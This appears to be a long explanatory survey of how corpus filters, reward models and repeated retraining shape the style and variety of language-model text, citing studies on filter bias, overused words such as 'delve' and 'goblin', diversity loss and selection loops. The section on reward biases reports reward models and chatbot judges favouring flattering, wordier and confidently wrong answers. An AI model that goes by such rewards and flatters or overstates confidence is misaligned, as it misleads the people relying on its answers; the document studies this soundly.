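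DCLM's classifier is a more direct concern because half of its examples of good writing come from OpenHermes, which consists largely of machine-written text. By the ratio formula, a web page that resembles a chatbot's answer more than an ordinary page should score high. DCLM-Baseline contains little AI text because its pages date from before 2023, but running the same classifier on newer crawls could admit much more. If 10 per cent of the pages were AI-written and they passed twice as often as human ones, their share would rise to about 18 per cent. Nobody appears to have measured the actual ratio of pass rates.

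In the most direct test so far, *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that filters did not generally favour machine text. They collected YouTube comments from 2018 and 2019 and generated comments on the same videos with 35 language models. They then combined the comments into documents of 256 to 512 tokens and ran them through deduplication and quality checks modelled on two industrial pipelines. Human comments had among the highest survival rates, as did comments by several models each given a theme to write about. Comments from a single model survived less often. Tripto and colleagues attribute the difference to variety, which is plausible because deduplication removes texts that are too similar.

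The classifiers at the end of the pipeline, by contrast, gave all groups similarly low grades for educational value. For general quality, machine comments written without set themes clustered in the middle category, while human comments were more spread out. Which group does better could therefore depend on the cutoff. A lenient cutoff would remove the lowest-rated human comments and few machine comments, while a strict one could favour the highest-rated human comments.

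The comparison also favoured both groups that did well. The human comments were among the top-ranked ones on each video, and the researchers had already removed spam and toxic comments. The models were given themes drawn from those same human comments. Text on ordinary websites has neither advantage, and short reactions to videos differ greatly from the long explanatory pages that educational classifiers prefer. The two studies suggest that deduplication disfavours repetitive machine text while a quality classifier can favour polished machine text, so the net effect depends on the pipeline.

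### How easily a classifier can tell corpora apart

Language models can often tell which corpus a text came from, even when the corpora draw on the same crawls, which suggests that filters do more than remove obvious junk. Mansour and Heckel trained a model with 160 million parameters to identify the source of texts from C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb. It was right 74.8 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing, although none of the three corpora uses a quality classifier like FineWeb-Edu's. With five corpora, accuracy was 61 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

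People find the differences much harder to see. Two machine-learning researchers studied samples of C4 and FineWeb, then sorted 100 texts by dataset, which took them an hour and a half on average. They were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with about 88 per cent for the model. A program that only counted words also reached 63 per cent, so vocabulary alone helps distinguish the datasets.

These accuracies set a minimum on how far apart the corpora are. With equal numbers of texts from each of two corpora, the best possible accuracy is one half plus half the total variation distance between them. This distance is the share of one corpus's probability that must move to turn it into the other. The model's accuracy of about 87 per cent on the main test implies a distance of at least 0.75. Choosing different pages could produce a distance that large only if the two corpora had few kinds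 of page in common.

Much of the difference between the corpora therefore probably comes from changes made within pages. C4 uses text already extracted by Common Crawl and drops every line without final punctuation, while FineWeb extracts text with different software and keeps such lines. The web part of Dolma borrows some of C4's rules, and the model distinguished it from C4 only 69 per cent of the time. The model distinguished DCLM-Baseline, which has unusual line breaks, from each of the other corpora at least 97 per cent of the time.

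The rewriting tests also suggest that layout helps distinguish the corpora. Accuracy was still 80 per cent after free rewriting, and fell sharply only when the instructions also discouraged lists and line breaks. The corpora also differed in content. Those with some machine-learned filtering contained much less advertising than C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, and FineWeb-Edu had far more science and education.

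Mansour and Heckel point out that the method is weak when corpora contain the same kinds of text in different proportions. Suppose science makes up 60 per cent of one corpus and 40 per cent of another, and they are otherwise identical. No classifier could identify the source of a single text more than 60 per cent of the time, even though a model trained on the first corpus would get 50 per cent more science than one trained on the second. High accuracy shows that corpora differ, but accuracy is a poor measure of how strongly their builders selected pages.

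Differences between corpora carry over to the models trained on them. Mansour and Heckel generated texts from three models that other teams had trained, one each on RefinedWeb, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, giving each model only a single starting token. A classifier trained only on the original corpora matched the generated texts to the right corpus 89.15 per cent of the time, compared with 89.76 per cent for real texts from those corpora. DCLM's line breaks must have made the task easier, so the result does not show that the models reproduced each corpus's mix of topics equally well.

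Mansour and Heckel tested whether the text a language model generates reflects the mix of sources its developers chose for training. They generated text from models whose training proportions are public and used a classifier to assign each text to a source. For most sources, the share of generated texts assigned to it was close to its true share of the training data. The main error was in separating C4 from other Common Crawl text, which overlaps with it.

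### The case for less filtering

Li and colleagues found that the filtering methods that worked best on small models also tended to work best on larger ones. Mohri and colleagues argue that this stops being true when developers have a great deal of computing power and a limited supply of text. They found that not filtering at all worked best under those conditions.

They took random samples of Common Crawl, starting with 670 million tokens, and made five filtered versions, from English-only text to the full DCLM-Baseline procedure. They then trained models of various sizes, repeating the text as often as it helped, and compared the best result from each version. Their main measure was average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a corpus of machine-written educational text. This made the test harder for the unfiltered sample, since all three are much cleaner than Common Crawl.

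Of the six samples, the unfiltered one gave the worst results when models were trained with little computing power. With enough training, models of 330 million parameters or more did better when trained on it than on any filtered version. A model with 15 million parameters never did as well with the unfiltered sample as with the first four filtered versions, and did not seem likely to.

The two findings are compatible because Li and colleagues had far more text than they could use. Their 7-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens from a pool of 7.85 trillion, or 1.8 per cent, which is about the share the DCLM filter keeps. A strict filter does little harm when most of the text would go unused anyway. In Mohri and colleagues' smallest sample, the same filter left only about 14 million tokens, so the models had to train on the same text many times.

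Researchers added junk to the training data in the form of random strings of letters and extra web pages with their words in random order. Both harmed small models, but the gap between models trained with and without junk closed as the models grew. With enough training, a 330-million-parameter model did better with the scrambled pages than without them, except when they outnumbered the normal text by eight to one. That run had not caught up when training stopped. Even a scrambled page shows which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris".

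A large model can use the preceding words to detect whether a page is scrambled and adjust its predictions. The first token has no preceding words, and there the model trained with scrambled pages lost its advantage. As with selection by topic, the prefix has to reveal the kind of text. Mohri and colleagues prove a simplified version of this result for a linear model that has to learn several unrelated tasks. With enough capacity, the model learns each task as well as it would alone, but with too little, the tasks interfere.

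False statements are more dangerous than gibberish because the context may not mark them as false. A model trained on many pages that name Copenhagen as the capital of France will learn the wrong capital. Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages related to questions in four MMLU subjects and used a language model to classify them. In every subject, pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by more than ten to one. The subjects included astronomy and medical genetics, where few people have a reason to spread falsehoods, so the ratio could be much lower for disputed political or medical claims.

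Using samples of up to 10 billion tokens, Mohri and colleagues measured how much training on unfiltered text a model needed to outperform one trained on text filtered by the RefinedWeb rules. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through the smallest sample and ten through the largest. Larger models needed fewer passes. Two ways of extending the trend to the full 240 trillion tokens both gave about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. The researchers put the largest current training runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, one two-thousandth as many, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030.

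The projection covers a 24,000-fold increase in the amount of text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so if a developer trained on the whole pool four times, as one of the two methods assumes, 10³⁰ operations would imply a model with about 170 trillion parameters. The projection also compares unfiltered text only with text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules, not with text filtered by a classifier such as DCLM's or by a mild filter that removes only the worst pages. In Nait Saada and colleagues' experiments, benchmark scores improved while loss on the good set got worse, so a lower loss may not mean better performance on the tasks a developer cares about.

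Mohri and colleagues list other limits. They trained only one common type of model and did not test what happens after preference training. Duplicates are rarer in a small sample than in the whole archive. Their text dates from before 2023, so it contains little of the AI-generated material in newer crawls. They say it is unclear whether that material would do harm.

For now, developers have far less computing power than the projection requires, so they still have good reason to filter. They could loosen their filters as they gain more. This would bring informal writing, unusual layouts and neglected topics back into the training data, but not the drafts, rejected papers and deleted posts that the crawler never collected.

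## Reward models and the style of machine-written text

An earlier selection has already shaped much of the machine-written text that reaches a corpus filter. The chatbot that wrote the text learned from choices that people or programs made among earlier outputs, and those choices affected its grammar, vocabulary and layout as well as its accuracy.

### From comparisons to a trained model

A reward model learns its scores from raters' picks between two answers to the same question. If the answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the Bradley–Terry rule gives the probability that a rater picks the first as

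1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

If two texts have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater picks either one is 50 per cent. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring text's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of three points raises it to 95 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded picks as probable as possible. The data usually don't include the raters' reasons.

Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. With the usual KL penalty, the ideal result is exponential reweighting by exp(r/β).

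Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, rearranges the same formula to solve for the reward. If p is the original model and q the ideal trained one, an answer's reward equals β log(q/p) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to that question. A comparison depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels, and the Bradley–Terry rule predicts each pick from q and p alone. The developer can therefore train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

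Rejection sampling is simpler. The developer samples several answers to each prompt from the language model, keeps the one with the highest reward model score (best-of-n selection), and then trains the language model on the selected answers by ordinary next-token prediction.

### Rewards for whatever accompanies preference

A reward model learns to reward any trait that helps it predict which answer raters picked, including traits the raters did not care about. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list, raters picked that answer 65.5 per cent of the time.

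Suppose raters prefer answers with lists to those without 65.5 per cent of the time, and a reward model turns this preference into a fixed bonus for lists of log(0.655/0.345), or 0.64. If a fifth of the original model's answers contain lists, ideal training raises the share to 32 per cent with β = 1 and to over 99 per cent with β = 0.1, where β sets the penalty for departing from the original model. A roughly two-to-one preference can therefore put lists in almost every answer. The raters may have picked the answers with lists because they were more complete, but a reward model can learn this only if the data include enough complete answers without lists.

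Bharadwaj and colleagues separated such traits by having a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one at a time. They showed the pairs to people, to four reward models and to three commercial chatbots acting as judges. The models favoured the version with a list 89.5 per cent of the time and the wordier version 60.1 per cent. People liked lists too, so the reward models seldom disagreed with them about structure. But the reward models disagreed with most people more than half the time on jargon and vague claims. The chatbot judges chose the flattering version in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of pairs, while people chose it in about half. The human figures come from only 100 pairs per trait.

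Some of these biases have since changed direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark. They used school mathematics problems, each with a short correct answer, a long correct answer and a wrong one. An older model picked the correct answer over the wrong one much more often when the correct answer was long. Several newer models picked it more often when it was short, apparently because their developers had overcorrected when choosing training data to remove the preference for length.

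All five reward models tended to favour confident wrong answers over hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer began with an expression of doubt, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6 per cent on average. Their scores also depended on how closely a text resembled the style of particular language models. A simple correction inside the model reduced the biases about length and hedging but worked poorly on those about flattery and model style.

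*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one trait can shift the pressure to others that accompany it, so a penalty on length may produce more flattery or confidence. It also cites a study by Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) in which answers grew longer when they were graded by checklist. In that study, 90.2 per cent of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including something, and a longer answer has more chances to meet them. Answers can therefore grow longer even if no rater prefers long ones.

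### Typicality bias

Raters may also prefer familiar wording for its own sake. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the resulting preference typicality bias. They measure how typical a text is by the probability p that a base model gives it, a base model being one that has had pretraining but no later training. They then write the reward as

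r(x) = u(x) + α log p(x),

where u is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. In exponential reweighting, the bias contributes a factor of exp((α/β) log p), which is p raised to the power α/β, so the optimum is proportional to

p(x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(x)/β).

If two answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for both, so only the power changes their relative probabilities. Suppose the base model gives two equally useful wordings probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1. The power is then 6. The sixth powers are 0.0467 and 0.0041, which renormalise to about 0.92 and 0.08. Without the bias, the power would be 1 and the probabilities would stay at 0.6 and 0.4. The effect is far larger for rarer wordings. One that starts out a twelfth as probable as the most common wording ends up about a three-millionth as probable.

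Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with the same correctness rating and tested whether the more typical answer in each pair was rated more helpful. The more typical answer tended to be rated higher, and the estimated α was 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. Typical answers might also be clearer, in which case some of this preference is for real quality.

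These estimates do not justify a power of 6 for long answers. The researchers fitted α to the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the total for the whole answer. The two are equal for a one-token answer. For a 100-token answer, an α of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the total, so with β = 0.1 the power is about 1.06 and the two wordings end up with probabilities of 0.61 and 0.39. The data are good evidence that raters lean towards typical text, but they don't show whether the lean is strong enough to explain the loss of variety in chatbots.

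The proposed remedy needs no retraining. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each, instead of one joke. A model asked for one joke tends to give the most typical one, but asking for several with probabilities should produce something closer to the range it learned in pretraining. In creative writing, this method raised measured variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed American states with probabilities, those probabilities were close to how often each state appears in a pretraining corpus, with a KL divergence of 0.12. Direct requests kept returning states like California and Texas.

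The probabilities may matter less than the request for several answers. In Zhang and colleagues' test, human judges rated the variety of jokes from 1 to 4. Direct requests scored 1.83, a plain request for five jokes 2.93, and the version with probabilities 3.01. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that the method did about as well as asking for many answers. With either request, the model can still produce much of the variety that its ordinary answers lack.

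### Human feedback and overused words

Readers noticed soon after ChatGPT's release that chatbots overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate". Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether human feedback is responsible. They had two versions of Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. One was the base model, and the other, Instruct, had also gone through supervised training and DPO.

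The verb "underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the base model's text and 124.9 times in Instruct's, a 29-fold rise. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4. That increase is clear, but the exact ratio means little because 0.6 per million is only one or two occurrences in a text of that size. Instruct used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and 813 of them were also more common in Instruct's text than in the abstracts' real second halves. The 814 included 28 of 32 words that earlier studies had identified as typical of chatbots.

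Juzek and Ward also studied raters, because comparing two models that differ in several stages of training cannot establish which stage is responsible. They had Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts, then chose 30 pairs of versions of similar length, one with many of the suspect words and one with few. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters, and kept 4,039 ratings after removing careless participants. The raters picked the version with more of the words 52.4 per cent of the time.

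Juzek and Ward report this result as highly significant, but it is fragile. Their main test treats all the ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs and each pair got about 135 ratings. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and pairs. It gives the same 52.4 per cent, but its reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. That puts the result only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, below the usual threshold for significance.

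The experiment does not test "delve" either, because Juzek and Ward removed every version containing it or any of 20 other notorious words that many people now recognise and dislike. In their earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), which had 201 participants in India, raters seemed to dislike text with "delve". The same may have happened here with "nuanced", the word that rose most. Raters picked the wordier-sounding version 46.6 per cent of the time when it contained "nuanced" and 54.5 per cent when it did not.

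A preference of 52.4 per cent is also small compared with the changes in the model. It corresponds to a reward difference of 0.096, and with β = 0.1 ideal training would raise the probability of an abstract full of such words, relative to its rival, by a factor of about 2.6. A 29-fold rise in one word's frequency would need much stronger optimisation, a stronger preference among the real raters, or another cause, such as supervised examples that already contained the word.

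In a similar case, OpenAI could inspect the reward itself. By November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" had become 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces much of the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its uses of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem that contained neither word.

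The Nerdy system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message, asked for playful language, which explains part of the concentration. But as training went on, creature words rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt, even though the reward applied only to samples with it. This is stronger evidence than the study of "delve" because it connects a particular reward to a particular word. However, the reward was for a personality, so the evidence does not show that ordinary raters' preferences caused the older habits.

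### How base and preference-trained models write

In most comparisons of grammar, base models write more like people than models trained to follow instructions do. *Do LLMs write like humans?*, as summarised in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), had models continue 500-word passages by human authors and counted 66 linguistic features. Models trained to follow instructions used present participial clauses, such as "reducing the risk of infection", two to five times as often as people. They used nominalisations, such as "the reduction of" for "reduce", 1.5 to 2 times as often. The Llama base models came closer to human text.

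*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found the same for OpenAI's old base model davinci-002 and for the base version of Llama 3.1. It also shows that style depends on decoding, the rule for choosing each token from the model's probabilities. GPT-3.5 did very well on one group of features at temperature 1, which samples from the unadjusted probabilities, but very badly at temperature 0, which always picks the most likely token.

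Newer models have not moved closer to human style in every respect. According to *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026), instruction-trained models from 2025 write news text with longer sentences but fewer kinds of grammatical construction and a narrower vocabulary than human journalists or older models. The older and newer models differ in data, size and training method, so preference training is only one possible reason for the change.

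The evidence on sentiment is weaker. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found more words related to anger in machine-written scientific text and more words related to trust in human originals, but the pattern did not hold when models paraphrased existing papers. The study compared machine-written text with human text, so it cannot show what preference training did. Testing whether preference training makes models more cheerful would require comparing the same model before and after that training.

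Base models are no longer a clean starting point for such comparisons. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* describes davinci-002 as the last of the base models it studies whose training data included no text from earlier language models. If a recent base model has already learned some chatbot style from the web, comparing it with its preference-trained version will understate how much of that style comes from preference training.

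### Which stage of training narrows the output

Between pretraining and preference training, developers usually train a model on examples of good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Any study that compares only the pretrained and final versions therefore combines the effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Some open models come with a saved version from each stage, which lets researchers measure the two effects separately.

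Zhang and colleagues did this with Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They measured variety in poems with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The variety score was 45.4 per cent for the base model, 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 after DPO. About 70 per cent of the loss came before the model learned from any comparisons, and DPO then roughly halved the remaining variety.

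Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested three versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks. The Think version learned from worked reasoning by two other models, and the Instruct version from answers by a wider range of models. The RL-Zero version went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows how much the variety of meaning in the outputs changed at each training stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

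| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

DPO removed far more variety from Instruct than from Think, probably because Think had little variety left by then. Instruct's supervised training started from the model produced by Think's first stage and recovered a median of 40 per cent of the lost variety, which suggests that broader examples help. For both Think and Instruct, the reinforcement learning stage used answers that a program could check. On school mathematics, this stage removed another 37 per cent of the base model's variety from Instruct, so raters' preference for familiar wording cannot explain that loss.

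These results rule out preference training as the only direct cause. They don't rule out an indirect role, because the supervised examples came from GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1 and other models that had already been through preference training or reinforcement learning. Some of the narrowing in the first column could come from an earlier model's preference training, passed on through its answers. Supervised training on varied examples need not narrow a model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that it can increase or decrease variety, depending on the model and the data.

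The preference method also affects how much variety a model loses. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and then tested it on news. Variety of meaning was 0.46 after supervised training alone. It fell to 0.24 with DPO and 0.21 with PPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, but only to 0.41 with KTO, another preference method. This design isolates the effect of the preference stage better than a comparison of finished products does, though these results cover only one model and one task.

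The format of the conversation can also make a chatbot's answers more alike. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the markers showing who is speaking have this effect even at a high temperature. Karouzos and colleagues tested a different part of the format by stopping Think from writing out its reasoning before it answered. Its answers became less accurate on hard tasks but hardly any more varied, so the researchers attribute the lack of variety to what the model had learned.

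### When preference training keeps or widens variety

A measure of variety that ignores quality gives nonsense a high score, since random text is extremely varied. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, asked models for open-ended programs and counted only those that ran without errors and behaved differently from one another. By this measure, preference-trained models produced more variety than base models, and models trained with reinforcement learning produced more than models with only supervised training.

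In code experiments by Shypula and colleagues, preference-trained models had more duplicates among their valid programs than supervised models did, but they wrote so many more valid programs that their total variety was greater. Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, of which 8 run and all 8 are different, while a preference-trained model writes 32, of which 28 run and 16 of those are different. The second model gives the user twice as many distinct working programs.

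They found a similar gain in stories, where another language model judged quality and similarity. If that model has the same preferences as the reward models, it may overrate stories from preference-trained models. The program results do not have this weakness, because the researchers ran the code.

The share of the lost variety that consists of mistakes depends on the task. Karouzos and colleagues compared the fall in variety among all answers with the fall among correct ones. On a test of following precise instructions, 83 per cent of the fall remained among correct answers, but on one programming test less than 10 per cent did. For stories, the trained versions beat the base model in over 97 per cent of comparisons by a language-model judge, but variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to about 0.20. Variety of wording in Think's stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so the model told similar stories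 in more varied language.

A model trained on this text loses little when broken programs are removed, but it is harmed when most of the plots are lost, even if each remaining story is better. RL-Zero kept nearly all the base model's variety in stories but was no better at writing them.

Developers can also select for variety. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several such methods, including DivPO, which favours answers that are both good and rare when it builds preference pairs, and CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise along with usefulness. These methods give extra selection weight to low-probability answers, the opposite of typicality bias. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) instead combines a preference-trained model with its base model.

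### Similarity across companies

Combining text from different companies' chatbots adds less variety to a corpus if the chatbots write alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports that different models often give similar answers. The researchers collected 50 answers from each model to 100 open-ended requests and compared the answers' embeddings, where a similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. Average similarity between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

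*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the answers of 43 of the models. Jiang and colleagues had used the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, about 0.1 to 0.2, as a baseline, but any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs exceeded 0.8, the level Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. The pairs Jiang and colleagues had compared exceeded it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains.

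The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues said the answers formed two clusters, the river and the weaver. The reanalysis showed that this was wrong and that the river dominated, with 90.2 per cent of the original answers using it and only 3.3 per cent using weaving. In new answers from 15 more recent models, 80.5 per cent used the river.

People might choose the river nearly as often, since the comparison is at least as old as Heraclitus, but neither team has a human sample to check this against. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one from paid online participants but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers. If paid raters also use chatbots, preference data could include choices made by existing models, though this case does not show how often that happens.

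Prompts also change the result. Asking the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés raised a measure of spread in the embeddings from 43.7 to 120.2 across the 15 models. The effective number of distinct ideas rose much less, from 3.3 to 4.0, and that change was not statistically significant.

Models can share ideas and still differ in style. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) found that reviews written by six recent models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek 3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, formed separate clusters by style. A corpus of text from several companies' models would therefore vary more in wording than one from a single company, but it might contain many of the same metaphors.

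None of these studies shows that preference training made the companies' models alike. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or training on one another's outputs as explanations, but say the exact causes are unclear. Shared reward data is another possible cause, since many open reward models learned from the same Skywork comparisons. To test this, researchers would need to measure how similar the companies' base models are and whether that similarity grows at each later stage of training.

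### How the style reaches later models

Chatbot style enters published text even when people write the first draft. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) had three models revise essays. The models cut pronouns by 40 to 60 per cent and increased adjectives by 57 to 90 per cent. When told to make only minimal edits, they still cut pronouns by 31 to 56 per cent. When people revised their own essays, the share of any part of speech usually changed by less than 5 per cent. A crawler that copies an essay revised by a model collects a person's argument written partly in the model's style.

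Developers also deliberately train models on generated text that was never published or crawled. Olmo 3 Think learned from about 2.3 million worked answers generated by two models. Such data can be more uniform than human answers even when every item is correct. *SCAR* (2024) observed that GPT-3.5's answers tended to follow one structure, with bullet points and similar transitions, while answers by many people varied more.

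The habit of mentioning goblins also spread this way. OpenAI found many examples with creature words in the supervised training data for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered such words from its training data. It could do this filtering because a word like "goblin" is easy to search for, whereas no single word identifies a preference for one plot or one kind of argument.

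Repetitive generated data can also make a model worse at its task. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 competition mathematics problems with each of several prompting methods, then trained three smaller models on the results. The smaller models' average accuracy on three mathematics tests started at 32.8 per cent. It fell to 30.6 per cent after training on problems from direct requests, but rose to 37.5 per cent with the best version of the researchers' method for getting more varied problems. The same models wrote both sets of problems, so the developer's choice of prompt determined whether the generated data helped or harmed the next model.

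## What happens when selection and retraining repeat

One round of choosing among a model's outputs can change their probabilities by only a limited amount. If the next model trains on the chosen outputs and people then choose among its outputs, the changes accumulate. After enough rounds, even a mild preference can determine nearly everything the model writes.

### The retraining loop

Ferbach and colleagues analyse the simplest retraining loop of this kind. A model generates K outputs, a user picks one according to the Bradley–Terry rule, and the next model trains only on the picked outputs. The developer doesn't need a reward model or a record of the rejected outputs.

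At very large K, each round is an exponential reweighting by exp(r(x)), so after t rounds the model is

p₀(x) × exp(t × r(x)) / Z,

where p₀ is the first model and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Reward maximisation with a KL penalty has the same optimum when β = 1/t. Ten rounds of picking favourites thus have the same effect as one ideal run of preference training with β = 0.1 and the same reward. A developer chooses β deliberately, but in the loop the effective penalty weakens every round without anyone deciding that it should.

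Suppose a model uses one wording 10 per cent of the time and another 90 per cent, and users prefer the rarer wording by 60 to 40. Let p be the rarer wording's share. With K = 2, a pair contains one of each with probability 2p(1 − p), and the rarer wording then wins 60 per cent of the time instead of 50. One round therefore adds 0.1 × 2p(1 − p), or 0.2p(1 − p), to p. With very large K, each round multiplies the ratio of the rarer wording's share to the other's by 60/40, or 1.5.

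| Rounds | Share with K = 2 | Share with very large K |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 11.8% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 22% | 46% |
| 10 | 43% | 86.5% |
| 20 | 85% | 99.7% |

A weaker preference only delays the takeover. At very large K, the wording passes 50 per cent after six rounds if users prefer it by 60 to 40, and after 55 rounds if they prefer it by 51 to 49.

### What the loop converges to

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r) rises every round until it approaches the highest value the first model could reach. The increase in one round is at least

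(K − 1)/K × Var[exp(r)] / exp(r*),

where Var is the variance across the model's outputs and r* is the highest reward. In the example with K = 2, this guarantees a share of at least 11.5 per cent after one round, slightly below the actual 11.8. The loop moves fastest when the model often produces both liked and disliked outputs, and slows down as the liked ones take over. The variance of exp(r) shrinks to zero.

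They also prove that if the first model gives the best-rewarded outputs any probability, those outputs end up with all the probability, in the same proportions as in the first model. For example, if two wordings tie for best and the first model uses them 10 and 5 per cent of the time, their shares end up at two thirds and one third. The loop therefore preserves variety only among outputs that users rank joint best. The KL divergence from this limit to the current model is minus the logarithm of the best outputs' share. In the large-K example it falls from 2.3 at the start to 0.78 after five rounds and 0.145 after ten.

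Under the same assumptions, a loop with no selection would never change the distribution. In these theorems, variety is lost entirely because of selection, not because a machine wrote the text.

### Reference data

Most corpora also contain text that the latest model didn't write. Ferbach and colleagues represent this by mixing the picks with reference data from a fixed distribution in every round. Say that two thirds of each training set is reference data in which the rarer wording keeps its original 10 per cent, and that one third consists of picks between two outputs. The share then settles where

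p = 2/3 × 0.1 + 1/3 × (p + 0.2p(1 − p)),

which gives 11.0 per cent.

How much reference data is enough depends on K and on the strength of the preference. For the same 60-to-40 preference, the wording settles at these shares:

| Reference data per round | K = 2 | Very large K |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 11.0% | 12.6% |
| Half | 12.1% | 16.3% |
| One tenth | 55% | 74% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

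The large jump between reference shares of a half and a tenth occurs because the picks alone can increase a rare wording's share only at a tenth. While the wording is rare, a very large K multiplies its share among the picks by almost 1.5. If picks make up half of the training data, they contribute about 0.75 times the wording's previous share, so it depends on the reference data to stay common. If picks make up nine tenths, they contribute about 1.35 times the previous share, and the wording keeps growing from its own copies.

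Ferbach and colleagues prove a general limit on this growth. If the share of picks in the training data, s, is below 1/K, no text ever becomes more than (1 − s)/(1 − sK) times as probable as in the reference data. The KL divergence from the reference data is at most the logarithm of that factor. With s = 1/3 and K = 2, the factor is 2 and the divergence is at most 0.69. The actual divergence in the example is about 0.0005.

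The bound is so loose because it has to hold for any reward. If a rare text won every comparison, its share of the data would nearly double over repeated rounds, because each round the reference data would supply two thirds of its original share and the picks would supply up to two thirds of its share in the previous round. With a choice among four, as on Midjourney, the theorem gives a limit only if the picks make up less than a quarter of the data.

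Reference data also protects texts that users dislike. Whatever the reward and K, every text keeps at least 1 − s times its reference share, because the reference data alone supplies that much. In the example, no text can lose more than a third of its reference share. This protection holds only if the reference data stays fixed. If people gradually adopt wording that is common in the model's output, newly collected human text will contain more of it too.

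### The loop with generated images

Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and ships. They first trained an image generator on its 50,000 training pictures. In each round, they used the model to generate 50,000 images, selected 2,500 through simulated Bradley–Terry choices, and trained the model on those.

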